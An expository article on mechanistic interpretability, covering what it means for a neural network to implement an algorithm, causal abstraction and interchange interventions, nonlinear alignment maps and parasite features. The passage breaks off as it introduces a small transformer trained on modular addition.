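# Neural networks as learned algorithms: how parameters carry out the steps, and what it takes to describe them

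## What it means to say that a network has learned an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. A training procedure sets them by starting from random values and gradually adjusting them until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the right ones. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have anywhere from millions to trillions of parameters. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained network uses its parameters to compute its outputs, though many people have assumed that so many numbers contain nothing a person could understand.

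Much of this work rests on the hypothesis that training leaves an algorithm in the parameters, meaning a procedure that reaches its output through intermediate steps. Many procedures can produce the same mapping from inputs to outputs, so the mapping alone does not identify the algorithm. If the hypothesis holds, different parts of a network perform different steps, and each part transforms internal values that earlier parts produced.

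In an informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means working out what the program does without its source code. The parameters correspond to the program's binary. The architecture, the fixed arrangement of operations chosen by the designers, corresponds to the processor that runs the binary. The activations, the internal values the network computes for a particular input, correspond to the contents of memory. A new input changes the activations but not the parameters.

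An image classifier accepts too many possible images for anyone to understand it by listing what it does on each. People can understand large programs with just as many possible inputs because the code is a finite description of the behaviour, and a network's parameters are a finite description too. The instruction y = x + 5 means little until one knows what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight fixes how one activation affects a later one, but it means little until one knows what both activations represent. Olah concluded that finding the network's variables is arguably the central task. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program only has to recover sensible variables that existed when it was written, whereas a trained network is not guaranteed to have such variables.

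### A network small enough to work by hand

A network computes in layers. A typical layer takes a vector (a list of activations), multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and then applies a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is $\text{ReLU}(z)$, which equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Without a nonlinearity, several layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, since multiplying by $W_1$ and then by $W_2$ is the same as multiplying once by the matrix $W_2W_1$. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, consisting of one weighted sum followed by the nonlinearity.

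One neuron is enough to find the larger of two numbers, by way of the identity

$$\max(a,b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a-b).$$

When $a=5$ and $b=3$, the neuron's input weights of 1 and −1 give a weighted sum of $1\cdot 5 + (-1)\cdot 3 = 2$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A direct connection with weight 1 carries $b$ to the output, which adds it to the neuron's activation, also with weight 1, and gets $3 + 2 = 5$. If the inputs are swapped, the weighted sum is −2, the ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is $5 + 0 = 5$. The input weights perform the subtraction, the ReLU replaces the result with 0 when $b$ is larger, and the output weights perform the addition. The neuron's activation is the intermediate result, the amount by which $a$ exceeds $b$.

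Another network could compute the same function from the average of the two numbers plus half the distance between them:

$$\max(a,b) = \tfrac12(a+b) + \tfrac12\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \tfrac12\text{ReLU}(b-a).$$

For inputs 5 and 3, this gives $4 + 1 + 0 = 5$. The two networks give the same output for every pair of inputs, but an intervention can distinguish them. If we force the neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ to 0 on these inputs, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 4.

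Someone who already knew the identity chose both sets of weights. Training has to find weights from examples such as "5 and 3 give 5", which do not include the subtraction step. The standard method, gradient descent, measures the error with a loss function, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the neuron in the first network starts with input weights 1 and −0.8. On 5 and 3 the output is $3 + 2.6 = 5.6$, which is 0.6 too high. With half the squared error as the loss, the slopes for the two weights are $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ and $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. Subtracting one hundredth of each slope changes the weights to 0.97 and −0.818 and lowers the output to about 5.40. (The first weight has moved away from its ideal value of 1 because one example cannot show which weight is wrong. Training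 on other examples moves it back.) The loss measures only the error in the output, so nobody specifies the steps the trained network uses.

In a larger network a single weight matrix can take part in several steps at once, and its entries, one at a time, show little of this. It helps to split the matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one matrix measures how much of its input lies along one direction, the read direction, and outputs that amount along another, the write direction. For example,

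$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece takes the difference of the two inputs and multiplies it by (2, 1). The second takes their sum and multiplies it by (0, 1). On the input (5, 3), the difference of 2 contributes (4, 2) and the sum of 8 contributes (0, 8), for a total of (4, 10), the same as the whole matrix gives. The 0 in the matrix's corner comes from a −1 in the first piece cancelling a 1 in the second, so it does not mean that a connection is missing. On the input (4, 4), the difference is 0, so the first piece contributes nothing, and deleting it would not change the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe this as one way that part of a network's parameters can go unused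 on a given input.

The same matrix can also be split into a piece that reads only the first input and writes along (2, 2), and a piece that reads only the second input and writes along (−2, 0). Both splits are equally valid algebraically. Parameter decomposition, the method that Bushnaq and colleagues use, adds the criterion that as few pieces as possible should matter on any one input.

### The parts of a transformer

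Most language models are transformers, an architecture that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a form that makes explicit how its layers read and write information. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a representation of the token. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. The stream works like shared memory and does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. At the end, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

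Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at the receiving position $i$ into a query, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns the vector at each possible source position $j$ into a key. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ then determine what moves. The head adds

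$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$. So queries and keys settle where the information comes from, while values and outputs settle what it is. The numbers $A_{ij}$ often go by the name "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they are activations. The network computes them afresh for every input.

MLP layers transform each position separately, through thousands of neurons like the one in the max example. Neuron $n$ has a read direction $k_n$ and a write direction $v_n$, with a nonlinearity $\sigma$ in between, and the layer adds up the results:

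$$y = \sum_n \sigma(x\cdot k_n)\, v_n.$$

The max network fits this format exactly. Let the residual stream hold the two numbers (5, 3). A neuron with read direction (1, −1) and write direction (0, 1) changes the stream to (5, 5), and the output reads off the second entry. (Real models often use a somewhat more complicated formula for the neuron's activation, but the write step is the same.)

### A table, a set of partial rules or a procedure

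Suppose a language model completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. Its parameters might hold a lookup table, with a stored answer for each pair of numbers. For numbers below 1,000, the table could need up to a million entries, and the model could not use them to work out a missing one. Or the parameters might hold a general procedure that works for any pair, such as column subtraction with borrowing. They might also hold a collection of partial rules instead, each of which applies to some pairs and narrows down the answer without fully determining it.

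*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four pretrained language models and concluded that they do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules, which it calls a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, one neuron was strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its write direction raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to remainders, to digit patterns or to two equal operands. None of these neurons picks out a result such as 158 alone, but they can do so together. For example, a rule for results from 150 to 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave only 158, 168 and 178. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough for correct arithmetic. The paper labels 91% of these neurons as heuristics, but a label required an overlap of only 0.6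 between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts that the rule predicts, so the labels can miss a good part of what a neuron does.

The same rules can apply to a calculation written in different forms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a small set of heuristic neurons in three Llama models that were used for the same calculation whether it was written in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem.

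A bag of heuristics counts as an algorithm on the broader definition, since the neurons compute intermediate values and the output combines them. Nikankin and colleagues say it is not one, but they reserve the word for a single cohesive method like the one children learn at school. Even a lookup table takes steps of a sort, since it matches the input and returns the entry. The differences that matter are probably ones of degree, in how many inputs each piece serves and what happens on inputs unlike the training examples.

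Good performance on familiar inputs is weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports an experiment on six tasks and calculates, for each, how long inputs must be before the correct procedure has met every situation it can face. This length is 2 for reversing a sequence, 9 for binary addition and 15 for modular arithmetic. No learner trained only on inputs shorter than this succeeded on much longer ones, and training on longer inputs did not guarantee success. On binary addition, learners trained on lengths up to 10 gave the right sums at those lengths but scored between 72.2% and 83.2% at lengths from 41 to 500, so they had not learned a general procedure for addition. The kind of solution can also change during training, as in small networks that first memorise the answers to modular addition problems and later compute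 them.

The hypothesis that a network has learned an algorithm concerns its weights. A transformer passes values through dozens of layers, so it computes in steps even when its weights are random. The presence of steps therefore does not show what the network learned in training. The distinction is similar in a field-programmable gate array, a chip manufactured as a generic grid of logic elements that an engineer then configures into a particular circuit. The same grid can become an adder or a table of stored values, depending on the configuration. In a neural network, the architecture corresponds to the grid and the weights correspond to the configuration.

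### Why the steps need not line up with neurons, heads or layers

The configuration would be easier to read if every step had its own neuron, head or layer, but only some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious feature in common. In another case, one layer had a dedicated car detector, and the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Neurons that respond to several features make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

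A likely explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with tiny networks that had to compress five features into two activations and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored additional ones in overlapping directions.

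Five features can share a plane if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, the readout is 1 along its own direction, about 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two far ones. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves only the right feature. When two features that are not neighbours occur together, each has a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the same subtraction and ReLU reduce to zero, while the absent feature between them has a readout of 0.62, which stays positive. The scheme is therefore useful only if features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues also showed toy networks computing absolute values in superposition, so computational steps can overlap as well as stored features.

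The same problem affects the weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat it as a central obstacle to going from explaining one output to explaining the model in general. The other obvious units have problems too. Rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. Neurons are better candidates because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, but how often they make good units is still disputed. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, neurons, heads and whole layers do not always correspond to single interpretable computations.

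### From hand-built nets to trained parameters

The idea that networks of neurons carry out procedures is much older than the means of testing it. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated neurons as all-or-none devices with thresholds, proved that nets of them can realise any logical expression that meets certain conditions, and showed how to build such nets by hand. They also observed that indefinitely many different nets realise the same expression. Around 1980 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing machine. For a cash register, the top level is what it computes and why: it adds, because that is how prices combine. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with carrying, and the bottom level is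 the physical device. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since one computation admits many algorithms and one algorithm can run on wheels or on transistors. The hypothesis that a trained network has learned an algorithm is a claim about Marr's middle level. In 2020 Olah and colleagues launched the circuits programme, which applied this hypothesis to networks that nobody had built by hand. It proposed that features are the basic units, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar circuits recur across networks. Researchers in the programme read a curve-detection algorithm off InceptionV1's weights, then set weights by hand to follow it and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. Much of the later work concentrated on activations. Bushnaq and colleagues, several of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, have turned back to the parameters because,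 according to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, activations are the inputs and outputs of the network's computations, and reading them does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

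## Theory: when does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

A network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10 might double its input and then add 2, or it might add 1 and then double. Nobody could tell which from the outputs. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, uses this example to ask what it would mean for a network to implement one of these algorithms rather than the other. Without an answer, the hypothesis that training leaves an algorithm in the weights has little definite content. Philosophers, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers have given incompatible answers.

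### Four positions

The standard view is that a network implements an algorithm when parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's steps. For example, a network that implements 2(x+1) needs a part that corresponds to x+1, while one that implements 2x+2 needs a part that corresponds to 2x. This is the view in most work in mechanistic interpretability and much of the philosophy of computation. Morrison, a philosopher at Barnard College, thinks it has had little success. By 2024, researchers looking for such parts had explained only a few behaviours in a few networks, possibly because most networks don't have such parts.

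Other researchers judge this by inputs and outputs alone, including the network's outputs on inputs it was not trained on. This is the usual approach in studies of compositionality, the ability to recombine familiar pieces in new ways. Generalisation is good evidence that the network is not using a lookup table, but it cannot show whether the network computes 2x+2 or 2(x+1), because both give the same result for every number.

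Morrison counts the philosophers Patricia Churchland, Paul Churchland and William Ramsey, and the neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, among those who doubt that algorithms are a useful way to understand networks. Lillicrap and Kording pointed out in 2019 that the code to train an image classifier fits in under 100 lines, while the trained classifier consists of millions of weights. They suggested that the training procedure is much easier to understand than the network it produces. A single well-tested mechanism in a trained network would refute the claim that networks never implement algorithms, but it would be little evidence against the weaker and more plausible claim that most of what a large network does has no short description.

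Morrison proposes that the algorithm a network implements depends on how quickly the network can learn other input-output mappings. The main test for the standard view does not settle Morrison's example, which helps explain the motivation for this proposal.

### Swapping an intermediate value

A network can carry information that it never uses, so a correlation between part of the network and a step of the algorithm is not enough to show that the part carries out that step. The usual test is therefore an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input, the source, and lets the rest of the computation continue as normal. If the internal value plays the role of a variable in the algorithm, the network's output should match what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

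Suppose an algorithm computes an intermediate value $v = f(x)$ and then an output $y = g(x, v)$. Swapping in the value from source $x_s$ while running on base $x_b$ gives

$$y = g(x_b, f(x_s)).$$

In the network, let $h(x)$ be the activations of one layer. An invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, converts them to new coordinates, one block of which is supposed to hold $v$. The experimenter replaces that block with its value on the source, converts back with $\phi^{-1}$ and runs the remaining layers. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the network's resulting output equals $g(x_b, f(x_s))$ for every pair of base and source. An algorithm with several intermediate values must pass this test for every combination of them. In practice, researchers sample pairs and report the share that match, called interchange intervention accuracy.

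The test can distinguish algorithms that always agree on ordinary inputs. Both $(a+b)\cdot c$ and $a\cdot c + b\cdot c$ give 9 on the base (1, 2, 3) and 54 on the source (4, 5, 6). Their intermediate values differ, and so do the results of swapping them:

| Algorithm | Value taken from the source | Output on the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| $(a+b)\cdot c$ | $a+b = 9$ | $9\cdot 3 = 27$ |
| $a\cdot c + b\cdot c$ | $a\cdot c = 24$ | $24 + 6 = 30$ |
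| $a\cdot c + b\cdot c$ | $b\cdot c = 30$ | $3 + 30 = 33$ |

The method cannot distinguish 2(x+1) from 2x+2. With 1 as the base input and 4 as the source, swapping in the source's x+1 gives 2 · 5 = 10, and swapping in its 2x gives 8 + 2 = 10. Each algorithm has a single intermediate value that determines the output, so the swap always produces the source's output. The two values are also linear relabellings of each other (doubling x+1 and subtracting 2 gives 2x), so any direction in the activations that tracks one also tracks the other. Forcing the value to 7 would give 14 in the first algorithm and 9 in the second, but someone would first have to decide which activation counts as 7, and that choice is what distinguishes the two algorithms.

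### Learning speed as the criterion

Morrison argues that the difference between 2(x+1) and 2x+2 is more than notation, because the two algorithms make different changes easy. A network that computes 2x+2 can learn 4x+2 by adjusting only its multiplier, but needs two adjustments to learn 4x+4. A network that computes 2(x+1) can learn 4x+4, which is 4(x+1), with one adjustment, but needs two to learn 4x+2, which is 4(x+½). A network that has memorised its four answers must change all four in either case.

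To try this out, Morrison built two networks with layers of 1, 8, 4, 8 and 1 units, which differed only in their random starting weights. Morrison trained both on 2x+2 until the loss fell below 0.1, then fine-tuned them (continued training on new data) on six other mappings. Three kept the constant (4x+2, 8x+2 and 12x+2) and three scaled it along with the multiplier (4x+4, 8x+8 and 12x+12). One network learned the scaled mappings faster, so Morrison infers that it does not implement 2x+2 and might implement 2(x+1). The other learned the fixed-constant mappings faster, which supports the opposite inference.

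Something about the two networks' weights must explain why they differ, and comparing their outputs would have missed it. Over the inputs 1 to 4, 4x+4 is further from 2x+2 than 4x+2 is, so it might take any network longer to learn, but that applies to both networks and can't explain the difference between them. Two networks are a small sample, and the result does not show that either one contains a part that equals x+1 or 2x, although Morrison's definition doesn't require such a part.

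Under this definition, the algorithm a network implements depends on the rule that updates its weights and on its training data, because learning speed depends on both. Two networks with identical weights could then implement different algorithms because different rules would update them, and it is unclear which algorithm, if any, a network implements if nobody will ever update its weights again. Morrison accepts these consequences and argues that they are less objectionable than they seem. They are still a large concession for anyone who thinks that the weights determine the algorithm, and learning speed looks more useful as evidence about a network's organisation than as a definition of its algorithm. *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025), a conference poster by Morrison and a co-author, develops the idea and presents it as an alternative to searching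 the brain for parts that match an algorithm's steps.

### Implementation as causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend the standard view by making "correspond" precise. Their definition has two steps. The first is a translation, which uses an invertible function to describe the network's activations in terms of new variables. The second sorts the new variables into groups, lets each group stand for one variable of the algorithm and ignores whatever is left over. The network implements the algorithm if interventions on the groups have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Let $\tau$ convert states of the network $N$ into states of the algorithm $A$, and let $\omega$ convert interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The condition is then

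$$\tau(\text{Run}(N_i)) = \text{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

for every allowed intervention $i$. Intervening on the network and then converting the result gives the same state as converting the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

Their main example, a task from animal psychology, is to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, with the objects matching in both pairs or differing in both. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. In a network with hand-chosen weights, two neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ for the first pair. With inputs of 0 or 1, both neurons are 0 if the inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they don't, so it takes both neurons to tell whether the pair matches. Here grouping the neurons is enough, and no translation is necessary. In earlier work on networks trained on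 the task, Geiger and other colleagues could not find any grouping of neurons that fitted the algorithm, but the algorithm did fit once they rotated the space of a layer's activations. Rotation is a mild kind of translation, and it makes sense because networks often store features along directions that do not line up with neurons.

The definition allows much stranger translations. For example, a circuit might check whether the first pair matches and, separately, compute the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but this can be worked out by comparing the first check with the final answer, so an invertible translation can treat it as a variable. Making the first pair "same" in the translated circuit then means setting the first check to "same" and replacing the single-step calculation with one that uses only the last two inputs.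 If such translations count, this circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm. Many people would say that it plainly does not. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that it does, but that saying so may not explain much about how the circuit solves the task.

### With a flexible enough map, any network matches any algorithm

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts as implementation, then very simple objects implement very complex computations. Later philosophers tried to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the causal structure to match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that requiring a match under interventions does not avoid it if the alignment map can be any invertible function.

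The multiplication example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer holds the three numbers $p = a\cdot c$, $q = b\cdot c$ and $c$, and the output is $p + q$. This network plainly computes $a\cdot c + b\cdot c$. Now describe the layer with the coordinates

$$s = \frac{p+q}{c}, \quad q, \quad c,$$

which is an invertible change as long as $c$ is not 0. The new coordinate $s$ equals $a+b$. On the base (1, 2, 3) the layer holds $p=3$, $q=6$ and $c=3$, so $s = 3$. On the source, $s = 54/6 = 9$. Putting 9 in place of 3 and converting back gives $p = 9\cdot 3 - 6 = 21$, and the output is $21 + 6 = 27$. That is the result for $(a+b)\cdot c$, from a network that never adds $a$ to $b$. The division and multiplication by $c$ happened inside the map. No linear map could have done this, because a linear swap changes the output by a term that depends on the source minus a term that depends on the base.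 Getting 27 requires multiplying the source's sum by the base's $c$.

The theorem extends this to any algorithm and network that together meet five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must have some vector of activations that leads to each possible output. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network in the right order, and the network must solve the task. If no layer loses information, each activation vector identifies the input that produced it, so the map can work like a lookup table that assigns each vector the value the algorithm's variable has on that input. After a swap, the map can convert the result into some vector that leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn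 such a map from a limited number of examples.

They also showed that such maps can often be learned. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a map by gradient descent until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. On the two-pairs task, they tested a three-layer network that was more than 99% accurate. Linear maps fitted the step-by-step algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which could indicate where the network stores the result of each comparison. When the map was a ten-layer invertible neural network, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. With complex maps, the outputs matched more than 80% of the time even on a network with random weights. For one algorithm, which starts by copying the first object, the match stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were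 too small.

The language model results are harder to explain away. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before any training. A model with random weights has not learned the task, so the map must have supplied most of the computation attributed to the model.

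The maps worked on new sentences, so they had not just memorised the training examples. But their accuracy was low when the new sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. This suggests requiring the match to hold on inputs quite unlike those used to find it. Geiger and colleagues base their reply to the theorem on the same idea. They grant that even a contrived map gives control over the network in principle, since it specifies what to change to get each result. But it does not help anyone predict what the network will do next. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the step-by-step algorithm, we expect the child to manage with arrows too. A map that fits only the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that these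 variables helped predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

Another restriction is to allow only linear maps. One reason to do so is that each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so later layers can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. For the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not say exactly why it should count in favour of linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have been doing some of the task. Some networks also store variables nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks that encode which symbol appeared by the direction of a vector and where it appeared by the vector's size. Linear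 maps will miss variables like these, but allowing nonlinear maps requires another way to rule out maps that perform the task themselves.

### Parasite features

Even linear maps can make a network appear to have a causal link that it lacks. In a thought experiment, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys", and adds one neuron to a middle layer. The neuron's activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. The subject's gender does not determine whether this model uses a singular or a plural verb, but an interchange intervention can make it seem to.

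Write the relevant part of the model's state as two numbers. The first is the gender neuron, and the second is the position along the direction that controls the verb, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Then "the man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). When the map is linear, swapping a single coordinate changes the base state $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

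where $h_s$ is the source state, $r$ is a read direction and $w$ is a write direction. This is a rank-one operation of the kind that also makes up weight matrices. Let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The two states differ by 2 along $r$, so swapping from "the woman" into "the man" gives $(-1,-1) + 2\cdot(1,1) = (1, 1)$, and the verb becomes plural. The intervention reads gender from a neuron that affects nothing and writes to a direction that has nothing to do with gender. The map provides the only connection between them.

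Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It needs a discriminating direction, along which two classes of input separate, and a steering direction, along which a push changes the output. They proved that an invertible linear map can join the two whenever the classes are far enough apart and tight enough. The reasoning is simplest when the directions are at right angles. Let the swap push the state along the steering direction by $k$ times the difference that it reads. Inputs from different classes differ by at least $D$, and the push must be large enough to change the output from any starting point, a distance of at most $m$, so $kD$ must exceed $m$. Inputs from the same class differ by at most $S$, and the push must not change the output by accident. If every state is at least a distance $g$ from the point where the output changes, $kS$ must be less than $g$. A suitable $k$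 exists whenever

$$\frac{g}{S} > \frac{m}{D}.$$

This condition doesn't require the model to use the two directions together. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions, so the same problem can arise even with the mildest maps in common use.

This can also happen in real models without an artificial neuron. Sutter and colleagues tried to impose on Pythia-1B the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Their map rotated a layer's activations, then applied a general linear function to just two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one of the two strongly shifted the model's probabilities towards the verb form the invented rule requires, with the largest effect at layer 4. Rotation alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. They then moved the model's state to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded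 how the output changed. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, and the verb changed along the other. When they repeated this for real number agreement, the sentences already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms, and the two directions could line up. They also trained a map for Llama 3.1-8B to tie a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, to its sentiment. On average, the swaps raised the probability of the target label relative to the other by a factor of 37.

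A false positive about gender controlling verb number does little harm, because nobody would seriously propose that it does. The addition result is more worrying because the feature was plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones digits to the tens. If a model represents the carry as a variable, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find one, with its best results at layer 20. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. We would expect a much larger drop if the model relied on those two dimensions to carry.

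They also retrained the map so that the carry would change the answer by a different amount, which worked for every amount from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the total because the ones digits sum to more than 9, so the maps must have created these links, and the map for 10 probably did too. Neither check is conclusive alone, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The results also don't rule out a carry variable, since the model could have one in nonlinear form. A model that adds with partial rules, like those Nikankin and colleagues studied, may not need one.

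Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a description to be right, even with linear maps. Geiger and colleagues separately require that an internal state count as representing a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The inert gender neuron carries the information, but the model does not use it. An interchange intervention shows only that pushing the state in a certain way changes the output. Removing the feature and checking whether ordinary performance suffers tests more directly whether the model uses it.

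### Many explanations of one small network

A network may also have too many explanations that meet the criteria for a match. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every subset of its neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that could compute XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. On average, each circuit had 535.8 ways to label every neuron as a logic gate consistently with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that passed interchange interventions perfectly. They found 159, with at least one for each algorithm.

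Some of this multiplicity is less alarming than the totals suggest. Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ on inputs of 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It will be labeled an OR gate if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2. Both labels describe the activations correctly but omit part of what the neuron does, which is to count the inputs that are on. A description in terms of the count would include both. The rule for circuits is also weak, because it only requires that a subset of the network can do the job alone. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism, either copy will pass, and so will many mixtures of the two. We can't determine from any of these circuits what the intact network relies on.

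It is harder to dismiss the finding that the number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where a candidate algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit labelling. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the numbers fell as gates were added, up to about four. That is a hopeful sign for language models, which do many tasks with the same weights, but nobody has shown that the trend continues that far.

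The network may still have a definite mechanism, since its weights are fixed and every intervention on it has a definite result. If two descriptions predict different results for an intervention, at least one of them is wrong about it. The counts show that the usual criteria leave many such conflicts unresolved. A circuit that meets the criteria may be one of thousands, so a researcher should not call it "the" circuit without further evidence. If two descriptions make the same predictions for every intervention that anyone cares about, choosing between them may not matter much. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use both.

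When the choice of explanation does matter, picking the simplest one is not enough. In these experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in requiring a description to cover all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out. Parameter decomposition has a similar requirement that ablating any combination of the pieces deemed unnecessary should not change the output. Many of the 85 XOR circuits would probably fail this kind of test, because they leave out some neurons that the intact network uses.

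## Small networks trained on a single task

Choosing between rival descriptions of a network is easiest when the network does only one thing and researchers can run it on every possible input. The standard case has become modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and worked out from its weights how it computes the answer.

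The input consists of the numbers $a$ and $b$ and an equals sign, each a single token. At the equals sign, the network outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network has one layer, with a residual stream of 128 dimensions, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss.

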